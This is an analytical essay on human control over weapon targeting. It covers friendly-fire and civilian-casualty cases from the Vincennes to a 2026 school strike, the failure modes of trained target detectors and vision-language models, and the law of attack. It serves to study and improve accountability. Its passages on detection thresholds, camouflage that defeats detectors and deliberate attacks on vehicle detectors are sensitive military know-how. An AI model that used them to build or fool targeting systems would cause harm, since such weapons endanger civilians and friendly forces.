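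3. A sailor checked the airline schedule and missed the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* puts this down partly to a dark control room, a change of time zone and the late departure.
4. With the aircraft about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. In the recorded data it was climbing steadily.
5. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the display in front of him. The captain fired when the aircraft was nine miles away.

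The radar had measured the airliner's height correctly. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and nobody had ever advertised that it could, so people had to do it. On the four-grade scale, the ship gets a 2 for information acquisition and a 0 for both information analysis and decision selection. Most of the errors were human errors in analysis.

Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation thought the captain had decided correctly on what he knew, but they disagreed about which errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was low enough to attack the ship whether it was climbing or not. Crowe also thought the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the aircraft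 would still have been "assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

Crowe's review largely defends the captain, so the way it discounts one error after another deserves some suspicion. But the point about the label is hard to dismiss. If Crowe was right, the most important piece of analysis was a rule written before the airliner took off, and a calmer control room might have shot the plane down anyway. Crist had the rule corrected.

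### The Tornado, March 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first accident involved a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met a battery computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a symbol on their screen indicating that such a missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both airmen.

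The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit didn't display. The missile battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that every coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could see little of the wider air picture. Its computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was thought to have.

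The machine made the error in analysis, using criteria that people had set too loosely. The crew then had a real decision to make, but almost no information to base it on. Even their IFF check was not fully independent of the Patriot computer's classification, because the computer already counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The same broken transponder therefore helped to produce the classification and then seemed to confirm it.

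The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) adds that a series of operational tests had already revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify what it tracked, but that operator training had not covered this problem. Hawley, an Army psychologist, studied the shootings at the request of the general in charge of air-defence training. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

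### The F/A-18, April 2003

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired, so batteries switched their launchers to standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

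Central Command's summary, as described in a news story in the AI Incident Database, has a slightly different first step: the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the coordination centre repeated the mistake. In both versions the error began in analysis, but the decision stage was also not working as its users thought. The director seems to have believed that a person would still have to approve the shot, which is a grade of 1 for decision selection. The actual grade was 2, because the system would fire unless somebody stopped it. Because of the safeguard that commanders had added to this stage, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

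An Army board concluded that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley regarded this conclusion as hindsight. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure, and a written profile would have helped only in the first case.

The two accidents look worse as a share of shots than as a share of flights. American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were wrong. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. That is about one error per 20,000 flights. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even rare mistakes can make friendly aircraft a large share of what a weapon shoots at.

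### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea as they came in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi drones and cruise missiles had attacked the cruiser's strike group shortly before.

The cruiser USS Gettysburg's information about nearby aircraft had been getting worse for hours before it shot down a Navy F/A-18. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the data link between ships and aircraft failed from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. The watch team also didn't know that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was faulty. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before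 firing. The radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew identified the first as an anti-ship cruise missile. The captain fired two missiles within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but for almost five minutes the officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to cease fire or break off.

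Gettysburg and Vincennes both carried Aegis, but their failures were nearly opposite. On Vincennes in 1988, the sensors measured the airliner's height correctly, but people reported the reverse. On Gettysburg in 2024, the equipment failed to mark friendly aircraft as friendly, and the crew trusted it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Gettysburg error therefore started in information acquisition, with a missing signal, and became an error of analysis when the crew treated that absence as meaningful.

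The Navy was much harder on this captain than it had been on the captain of the Vincennes. Investigators found that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and the Navy relieved him of command. They also concluded that people at several levels could have prevented it. The cruiser had operated with its strike group for only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes too little joint training and a crew that did not challenge its leaders forcefully enough.

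### The school at Minab, 2026

All four of those errors happened in air defence, where a crew has minutes at most to act. The most serious recent case comes from planned bombing. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

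The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. In July, lawmakers pressed it to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). The report was still unpublished on 23 October, so everything known about its contents comes from officials who talked to journalists, mainly at Bloomberg. This is weaker evidence than the earlier inquiries.

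*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that those officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The site had once been a military facility. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, adds that commercial images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

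Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information in target files. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

If these accounts are right, nobody checked whether the file was out of date. The staff thought the software did it, and the software's maker thought it was the customer's job. The software may have made the error less likely to be caught, but it did not create it, since an officer with a paper list of old military sites could have picked the same building. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though this is an informed opinion and not a finding. If he is right, decision selection was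 at 0 or 1, where most governments say they want it.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could work well if someone has clearly assigned the software to find outdated files and tested whether it can.

### Whether a human decision stops an earlier error

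The table gives the grades for the two stages that matter most here. The Gettysburg's grades are ranges because the published accounts don't make clear how much the software proposed, and the Minab row is based on press reports.

| Case | Analysis | Decision selection | Where the error arose | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | 0 | 0 | Analysis, by people | A look at the altitude display |
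| Tornado | 2 | 1 | Analysis, from criteria set in advance | Waiting, the missing IFF codes, a wider air picture |
| F/A-18, 2003 | 2 | 2, though the director apparently believed 1 | Analysis, then decision selection | Knowing the mode, aborting the missile |
| Gettysburg | 0 to 2 | 0 or 1 | Acquisition, then analysis | Working IFF, better contact with the carrier |
| Minab | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | Analysis, from an old target file | The 2019 note, newer images |

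The score of 1 for the Tornado shootdown follows the British account, in which the Patriot crew launched the missile. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating procedure in the war as largely automatic, which would favour a 2.

In every row, a person or a system had misidentified the target before the decision to fire. In three of the five, and probably in Minab too, a person then approved the attack. This supports the worry that a low grade for decision selection can be misleading. The captain of the Vincennes had complete authority to hold fire, but other people had already identified the aircraft as a diving F-14, and his decision would have been reasonable if they had been right.

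However, the cases do not show that automating the analysis caused the failures. People did the analysis on the Vincennes and got it wrong, so moving analysis from a 2 back to a 0 would not have solved the problem. The errors also did not always require time pressure. In the Tornado case, the crew had about a minute, but the information about the school had been available for years.

The person's access to independent information seems to matter more than either, as Douer and Meyer's model predicts. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no evidence beyond the computer's classification. The adviser on the Vincennes had a correct display within reach but relied on a colleague he trusted. An independent source is therefore necessary, but the person also has to look at it.

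It is reasonable, and partly right, to object that the decision stage was sound and that the people in it performed badly and needed better training. The Gettysburg's investigators thought the error was avoidable because the captain had enough information to know better, and the Army board thought the same of the tactical director in 2003. But the objection relies on the judgment of investigators who already knew the answer. Information described as available can be a single correct item among dozens that were wrong or missing.

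### Errors that people caught

The captain of the Vincennes at first resisted the wrong identification. He had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, and his air-defence adviser wanted to, but he held off because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions he would have expected from an attacking fighter. This independent evidence delayed the shot by about three minutes. He agreed to fire only when the aircraft was close, still silent and, as far as he knew, diving.

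Another American warship, USS Sides, was tracking the same airliner. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the Sides crew judged the aircraft non-hostile and turned its attention elsewhere seconds before the Vincennes fired. Sides was apparently not involved in the gunfight. A correct human judgement was therefore possible from similar data, but the crew that made it was not the one deciding whether to fire.

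The best-known success comes from early warning. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated a handful of incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, and later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. He had no weapon to fire, but he stopped the system's error in analysis from going further by using knowledge that the system lacked.

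The Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 and didn't fire on it. This might be another success, but the published accounts don't explain why the ship held fire, and the crew may have run out of time before the radio call.

### What a handful of accidents can't settle

Five cases are a small sample, and they are in the record because they went wrong. All involve American forces, and four involve air defence. The armed forces that investigated them had an interest in the outcome. Much of the evidence is secret. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the Navy removed many of the conclusions from its Gettysburg report before releasing it.

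The Patriot shootings are unusual in having a published count of correct engagements, but even they don't reveal how good the crews were at catching mistakes. Let e be the share of friendly sorties that the system mislabelled as missiles, and c the share of those errors that people caught in time:

Wrong engagements = 41,000 × e × (1 − c) = 2

The system made two errors if crews caught none of them, 20 if they caught nine in ten, and 200 if they caught 99 in a hundred. The two accidents therefore can't show whether the human check was worthless or excellent. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls from the 1991 Gulf War, so crews or luck had prevented at least a few accidents before, but nobody has published a count. To estimate the catch rate c, armed forces would have to log every target that a person refused and then establish which refusals were right.

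## When a trained network does the perceiving

After the Tornado accident, investigators could read the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile and see that people had made them too broad. A trained network instead relies on millions of numbers that a training program has adjusted, and an investigator who read them would learn almost nothing about why the network mistook a bus for a launcher. Learned perception is detection or classification by a model that learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It makes the four grades harder to assign, and the grades leave out more of what matters when a weapon uses it.

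### From pixels to a target

A detector receives an image as a grid of numbers that record how bright each pixel is. Suppose a drone's camera shows a tank beside a barn. In a common design, the detector works like this:

1. Layers of small filters pass over the grid. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes, such as a turret.
2. For many positions in the image, the network produces a candidate, which consists of a box and a score between 0 and 1 for each class of object in its training data.
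3. Software discards every candidate whose score falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Where several of the remaining boxes cover the same object, software keeps the one with the highest score.
5. The result, such as "tank, 0.81" with a box around it, goes to an operator's screen or to the weapon's guidance.

The network learns its filters from labeled images; nobody writes them by hand. People collect the images, draw a box around each object of interest and label it. A training program runs the network on these images, measures how far the network's boxes and labels differ from the human ones, and adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many thousands of times.

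A score of 0.81 may not mean that the object has an 81 percent chance of being a tank. Testers have to measure how often objects with that score really are tanks, and the result can change with the terrain. Software treats the object as a target only if its score reaches the threshold. With the same image and network, the weapon would detect a tank at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.85.

### The value judgement in a threshold

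Setting a threshold means weighing benefits against harms, which makes it decision selection under the 2000 model. Suppose the score p really is the probability that an object is a target. Let B be the benefit of hitting a target and H the harm of hitting something else. Attacking does more good than harm on average if

pB > (1 − p)H, which means p > H / (H + B)

If hitting the wrong object is nine times as bad as hitting a target is good, the threshold should be 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 treats the two as equal. Whoever set the threshold may never have compared them, since detection software usually comes with a default value that an engineer can leave in place.

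The threshold also affects information acquisition, because it filters out candidates before the operator sees them. A single network and its threshold therefore affect three of the four stages.

An analyst can still separate analysis from decision selection on paper by assigning the network's scores to the first and the threshold to the second. For a weapon that finds its own targets, the profile is (3,3,3,3) either way. The separation matters more for a SPICE-250 with an assigned target. The weapon gets a 0 for decision selection because a pilot chose the target, but somebody else, perhaps at the manufacturer, chose how closely an object must match the learned description before the bomb steers into it.

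### Rare targets and false alarms

How often a flagged object really is a target depends heavily on how rare targets are. Let t be the share of objects that are targets, d the share of targets that the network finds, and f the share of other objects that it wrongly flags:

Share of flags that are right = td / (td + (1 − t)f)

Suppose a weapon's network examines 1,000 objects in a valley, of which 20 are targets. It finds 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. These numbers and the variations in the other columns are invented.

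| | First valley | New terrain | Stricter threshold | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets among 1,000 objects | 20 | 20 | 20 | 500 |
| Share of targets found | 90% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Targets flagged | 18 | 18 | 14 | 450 |
| Other objects flagged | About 20 | 49 | About 5 | 10 |
| Flags that are right | 48% | 27% | 74% | 98% |

In the first valley, fewer than half of the flags are right, because the 2 percent false-alarm rate applies to 980 objects, while the 90 percent detection rate applies to only 20. In the new terrain, more rocks and farm vehicles resemble targets, so the false-alarm rate rises to 5 percent and only about 27 percent of the flags are right. If the weapon attacks everything it flags, it makes 49 wrong attacks instead of about 20, although its stage profile is (3,3,3,3) in both places.

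A stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms in the first valley, but the weapon then misses six targets instead of two. Testing the network cannot show which setting is better, because that depends on what the missed targets could do and who is near the wrongly flagged objects.

The last column shows how a fairly run test can mislead. In the balanced set, half the objects are targets, and the same network is right 98 percent of the time. Researchers often assemble their data without regard to how rare the objects are in the field. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), for instance, includes a dataset in which half of the selected frames contain vehicles. This is sensible for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise over a real valley.

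### Choices that come long before activation

People largely determine what a weapon with a trained network will attack when they define the network's classes and label its training images. Eker and colleagues put all the vehicle types they kept into one class, "vehicle". That suited their study, which was about finding vehicles, but a weapon using this detector could not tell an ambulance from an armoured carrier.

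Labelling conventions differ too. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, reviewed nine public datasets of infrared images for spotting drones. Some labellers drew boxes tightly around a drone's body, while others included its arms and spinning propellers. Some labelled blurred or half-hidden drones, and others left them out. In one dataset, a few boxes contained little or no drone. A detector that has never trained on half-hidden drones will probably be bad at finding them, and a test set that leaves them out won't reveal the problem.

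Several of the datasets have timestamps or aiming marks burnt into the picture. A network can learn to use these marks to locate the drone, and then do worse with a camera that doesn't add them.

Wrong labels can do more harm than missing ones. Eker and colleagues used several image-generating models to turn colour photographs into artificial infrared images for training. One model moved some vehicles as it redrew the scene, so the original boxes labelling them no longer fitted. Detectors trained on its images did worse than detectors trained without artificial images.

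Machines now draft many of the labels. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues used a general-purpose detector, Grounding DINO, to draw boxes on their artificial images. They kept the boxes that scored above 0.35 and corrected the mistakes they saw. Eker and colleagues used the same detector to draft labels for one dataset. People who correct a machine's labels may miss its errors, just as people who check its targets do. If the same detector drafts both the training and test labels, its blind spots could pass into both the weapon and the test that should expose them.

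A stage profile's task list begins with the first search, so it leaves out the choices made when the network was trained. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory count selecting training data, setting requirements and testing among the ways people control a military AI system. They also point out that people must rely more on this earlier control when nobody can supervise a weapon in real time, for example because of jamming or the speed of an attack. This seems right, because when a weapon searches alone, the people who decided which trucks to label as launchers may have more influence over what it hits than the person who fires it.

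### Tests in unfamiliar conditions

Most studies of detectors report mean average precision, or mAP, which reflects both whether the labels are right and how well the boxes fit. The fit is the area the detector's box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. For each class and each required fit, testers lower the confidence threshold step by step and plot the share of flags that are right against the share of objects found. The area under this curve is the average precision. Testers then average these values over the classes and over required fits from 0.50 to 0.95, and usually multiply by 100, so a perfect detector scores 100.

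An mAP score of 60 doesn't mean that the detector finds 60 percent of targets. The score combines results from many thresholds, while a weapon uses one, so two detectors with the same mAP could have quite different false-alarm rates in the field.

Stein and colleagues used mAP to test the effect of camouflage. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged, and tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles of seven of those types. Its score fell from 86.6 to 56.8. They then tried several ways to prepare it, by adding training images in which black bars or computer-generated camouflage covered part of the vehicle:

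| Training images | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| One quarter with black bars | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| One quarter with generated camouflage | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Half with camouflage from a specially tuned generator | 85.6 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Foliage and netting break up a vehicle's outline, while multi-spectral camouflage mainly changes its surface. The vehicle was still plainly visible in most of the photographs, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another. A weapon that confused the types could attack a friendly tank, since the seven types included the Russian T-90 as well as the American M1A2 and the German Leopard 2.

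The experiment included only 69 photographs of multi-spectral camouflage and tested one kind of detector, but the drop for foliage and netting is far larger than the variation between repeated runs.

A change of viewpoint can degrade detection as much as camouflage. Eker and colleagues trained a detector on infrared images from drones that flew mostly at 40 to 120 metres. It scored 63.3 on test images from the same datasets and 50.8 on an unfamiliar dataset with a similar viewpoint. It scored 25.6 on images from drones flying at 5 to 20 metres, although these also showed vehicles in the same infrared band.

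Unfamiliarity explains only part of that last drop. Adding real infrared images taken from low altitude to the training data raised the score to 52.3, still 11 points below 63.3. About 27 of the 38 lost points were therefore due to a lack of suitable training data, and the rest probably reflects a harder test or too few examples. Artificial infrared images raised the score to 41.6 at best, when combined with black-and-white versions of the photographs. But making the artificial images required colour photographs of the new setting, which an army may not have before it gets there.

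Missed targets are the greater danger for a gun that protects a base from drones. Lenhard and colleagues trained seven versions of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, on different sets of infrared images. The best combination of detector and training set still missed more than 40 percent of the drones. It did worse when drones were very small, appeared against cluttered urban backgrounds, or were about as warm as the background. Training data mattered more than the detector's size or generation, so collecting better images may help more than buying the newest network.

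These results are for single frames, and a gun's camera would take many. Misses in successive frames are not independent, because a drone that is tiny and faint in one frame will usually look much the same in the next. If the chance of a miss were 40 percent in each frame, the chance of missing the drone in five frames in a row would therefore be higher than the about 1 percent that independent misses would give.

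There is less public evidence about deliberate deception. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a way to alter a vehicle's appearance so that detectors fail, and reports that one version is less effective in views from the ground. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, lists resistance to deception and jamming among the basic requirements. An ordinary false-alarm rate is a poor guide to this danger because testers measure it on scenes that nobody has arranged to cause errors, and an enemy who finds one pattern that works can paint it on every vehicle.

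### Models that take instructions in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe et al., 2025) combines such models with an ordinary detector. The detector searches only for "vehicle" and crops out whatever it finds, and the language model then names the type of vehicle.

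One reason for this arrangement was the difficulty of setting a score threshold. The detector could draw a good box around an unfamiliar vehicle but give it a score between 0.001 and 0.1, so a normal threshold would have discarded the detection. Scores also changed with the keywords the researchers typed in, so a threshold that worked for one list might not work for another.

On images of eight classes of military vehicle, GPT-4o's best result was 73.6 percent correct at 1,000 metres and 73.5 percent at 2,000 metres, but only 36.4 percent between 3,000 and 5,000 metres. A manufacturer that had tested only up to 2,000 metres would have seen no sign of this drop.

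The same study added simulated rain to 200 artificial desert images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best score fell from 73.3 to 66.1 percent, while GPT-4o's rose from 69.0 to 70.9 percent. With so few images, neither change means much. In one error, GPT-4o labelled a tank in heavy rain as a boat, and its explanation described a curved hull and surrounding water. An operator who read only the explanation might have found it convincing.

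These models date from 2024. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 vision-language models, many of them newer, on 10,738 overhead images of military scenes. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest average score, 71.4 percent. The models were much better at describing a scene than at locating a particular object in it. GPT-5.4 was the best at this second task and located the object in 49.9 percent of cases. The next best model managed 25.8 percent, and most of the open-weight models were close to zero.

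Those figures may not accurately reflect what the models can do. Gemini-3-Flash scored exactly zero at locating objects, which suggests that some models gave coordinates in a format the test didn't accept. GPT-5.4 had also written the descriptions the models had to match, which may have helped it. Models released since may do considerably better.

One task was to classify a facility as civilian, military or dual-use, which is close to a judgment targeting staff have to make. Gemini-3-Flash got 87.4 percent right and GPT-5.4 got 30.3 percent. Phi-3-Vision, a small model that did poorly on many of the other tasks, scored highest at 96.8 percent. Because the images come from military scenes, a model could score very well by nearly always answering "military". If Phi-3-Vision did this, it would be among the most dangerous of the models to use over a city.

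*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy alone is not enough to judge multimodal large language models, because they can be overconfident, follow instructions inconsistently and draw conclusions that an image doesn't support.

Vision-language models also change who sets the target profile. *DroneGround* (2026), a paper on recognizing what a drone is carrying, describes models that work from a text description instead of a fixed list of classes. A commander could type "truck with a launch rail" an hour before the attack. This would improve control by moving an important choice from a labelling team to the person responsible for the mission. But nobody would have measured the model's error rate for that phrase. And if the commander typed "the most dangerous vehicle", the model would do both the analysis and the choice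 of target in a single answer.

An end-to-end network would turn pixels directly into steering commands, as some experimental driverless cars do. No weapon that works this way seems to have been publicly tested. An analyst could still give it (3,3,3,3), because nobody would do any of the four tasks after activation. But the weapon might produce no box, label or score along the way, which would leave accident investigators unable to compare its sensor data with its identification of the target, as they could with the recorded data from the Vincennes.

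### Additions to the profile

Splitting information analysis into two parts would record more of what a network does. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* separates detection, which locates a possible target, from classification, which establishes what it is. The tests above show that the two can fail separately. Camouflage mostly caused errors about the type of a vehicle that was plainly in view, while the infrared detectors often missed the drone altogether. The split is useful if a person or a second program acts between the two steps, as in the arrangement Ranasinghe and colleagues tested. It adds little for a detector like YOLO, in which one network produces the box and the label together, so both parts would always get the same grade.

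A better addition is a set of written entries beside the grades. Here is an invented example for a drone that searches for rocket launchers:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who set the target profile, and when | The maker's labelling team, 14 months before launch |
| Who can change the threshold | Only the maker, which set it at 0.80 |
| Conditions tested | Dry farmland, daylight, no netting, up to 2,000 metres |
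| Error rates at that threshold | Finds 90% of launchers, flags 2% of other objects |
| How common targets were in the test | 20 in every 1,000 objects |
| What the operator sees | Video with boxes, but no rejected candidates |
| Learning after deployment | None on the drone; the maker retrains the network twice a year |

Boardman and McNeish offer some support for this. They report a NATO team's six dimensions of human control, which include whether people have time to act, can predict what the system will do, and understand where its information comes from and how accurate it is. The four-grade scale covers time and the ability to intervene, but not prediction or understanding.

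The entry for conditions would be the hardest to fill in honestly. "Tested with camouflage" could be true of a detector that works against netting but fails against foliage. A long list of conditions would be more accurate, but few commanders would read it before a launch, and the manufacturer would have good reason to keep it secret from the enemy.

The profile includes an entry for what the operator sees because a person needs evidence beyond the machine's label to catch its mistakes. Even live video may not provide that evidence, since a vehicle at 4,000 metres may be a smudge. Lenhard and colleagues also explain that thermal cameras usually compress the sensor's signal and adjust the contrast from frame to frame, and that some also sharpen the picture. The entry should therefore specify which picture the operator gets and whether a vehicle is recognisable in it.

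Learning after deployment needs its own entry because it changes the target profile without changing any of the four grades. Lundgren and Wood treat it as an optional term in their definition of an autonomous weapon system. They argue that weapons that keep learning in the field almost certainly can't undergo the testing they need, and that naming them separately would make it possible to ban them in advance without banning other autonomous weapons.

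Retraining between missions is different because engineers can test each new version before anyone uses it, but they would have to repeat all the tests. In the camouflage experiment, the training mixture that worked best against multi-spectral camouflage did worse against foliage and netting than the best mixture for those. The error rates for one version are therefore weak evidence about the next.

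The four-grade scale could also cover updates to the network. A weapon would get a 0 if people retrain the network and a 1 if the weapon proposes a change that people must approve. It would get a 2 if it changes itself and a person can reverse the change before the next attack, and a 3 if nobody can.

### Authority and reliability

A profile could reasonably record only authority and leave reliability to testing. The grades describe who may do a task, which doesn't change with the weather. Error rates vary with location and with each software update, so a profile that included them would soon be out of date. Mixing the two might also invite abuse, because a manufacturer could argue that a weapon with very few errors deserves a 2 instead of a 3, even though nobody can stop the weapon.

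Lundgren and Wood point out that a definition covering only weapons that "can" select and engage targets would, read strictly, exempt a weapon from regulation whenever it broke down. They think classification should depend on what designers built the weapon to do, not on what it can do at the moment. By the same reasoning, a detector that fails in fog has the same authority as one that works in fog.

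This is convincing for the grades, but the other entries still belong in the profile because most of them are about authority: who set the target profile, who can change the threshold, what the operator sees and whether the weapon may alter its own network. The four grades omit these questions only because Parasuraman and colleagues designed the stages for work that begins when a system starts sensing.

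Tested conditions and error rates belong in a separate test record that names the software version and the threshold. A commander needs both the profile and the test record before a launch. In the invented valleys, the profile shows that nobody can stop a wrong attack, and the test record shows whether to expect about 20 wrong attacks or 49.

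## What the law of attack requires at each stage

A commander's decision to launch a weapon that will probably make 20 wrong attacks in a valley raises legal as well as technical questions. The main rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but many of its rules on attack also bind states as customary law.

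Three principles cover most of what an attacker has to do:

- Distinction means attacking only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
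- Precautions are practical steps to protect civilians. They include verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians, picking the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage, and calling off an attack on something that turns out not to be a lawful target.

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions are older than the four stages and don't match them one to one. Distinction mainly concerns information analysis, because it depends on a conclusion about what an object is. Proportionality falls under decision selection, because it compares a harm with a benefit, and the 2000 model uses that kind of comparison to separate decision selection from analysis. Precautions apply at all four stages, from collecting intelligence to breaking off an attack in flight.

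The main precautions fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought this could realistically mean only senior commanders. Sari finds that most states now take a broader view. Under the British military manual, even a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative has these duties, because the test is whether a person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack. The duties would therefore cover a drone operator who chooses a vehicle on a screen. They probably don't cover the team that labelled the training images. States must assess that team's work in the legal review of new weapons, which the protocol also requires.

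### The duty to verify a target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that what they are about to attack is a lawful target. Sari argues that this duty applies to the particular object, not its type. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but an object that looks like one on a sensor may be a lorry.

Courts have taken the same approach. In a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In another case, the tribunal's appeal judges did not accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful.

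Sari divides verification into four elements. Take the warehouse that may hold ammunition:

1. Gathering information. Analysts collect images, intercepted calls and reports about the building and what surrounds it.
2. Assessing reliability. Someone asks how old the images are, whether the sources are any good and whether the enemy could have planted the evidence.
3. Legal characterization. Someone applies the law to these facts and concludes that the warehouse is, or is not, a military objective that nothing else in the protocol protects.
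4. Individuation. The crew confirms that the building in front of them is that warehouse and not the similar one next door.

The duty to verify a target continues until the attack begins. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere. Danish and Norwegian manuals add that putting a target on an approved list is not enough, because the intelligence behind it has to stay current. If the press accounts of the Minab strike are right, verification failed there because the intelligence was not kept current.

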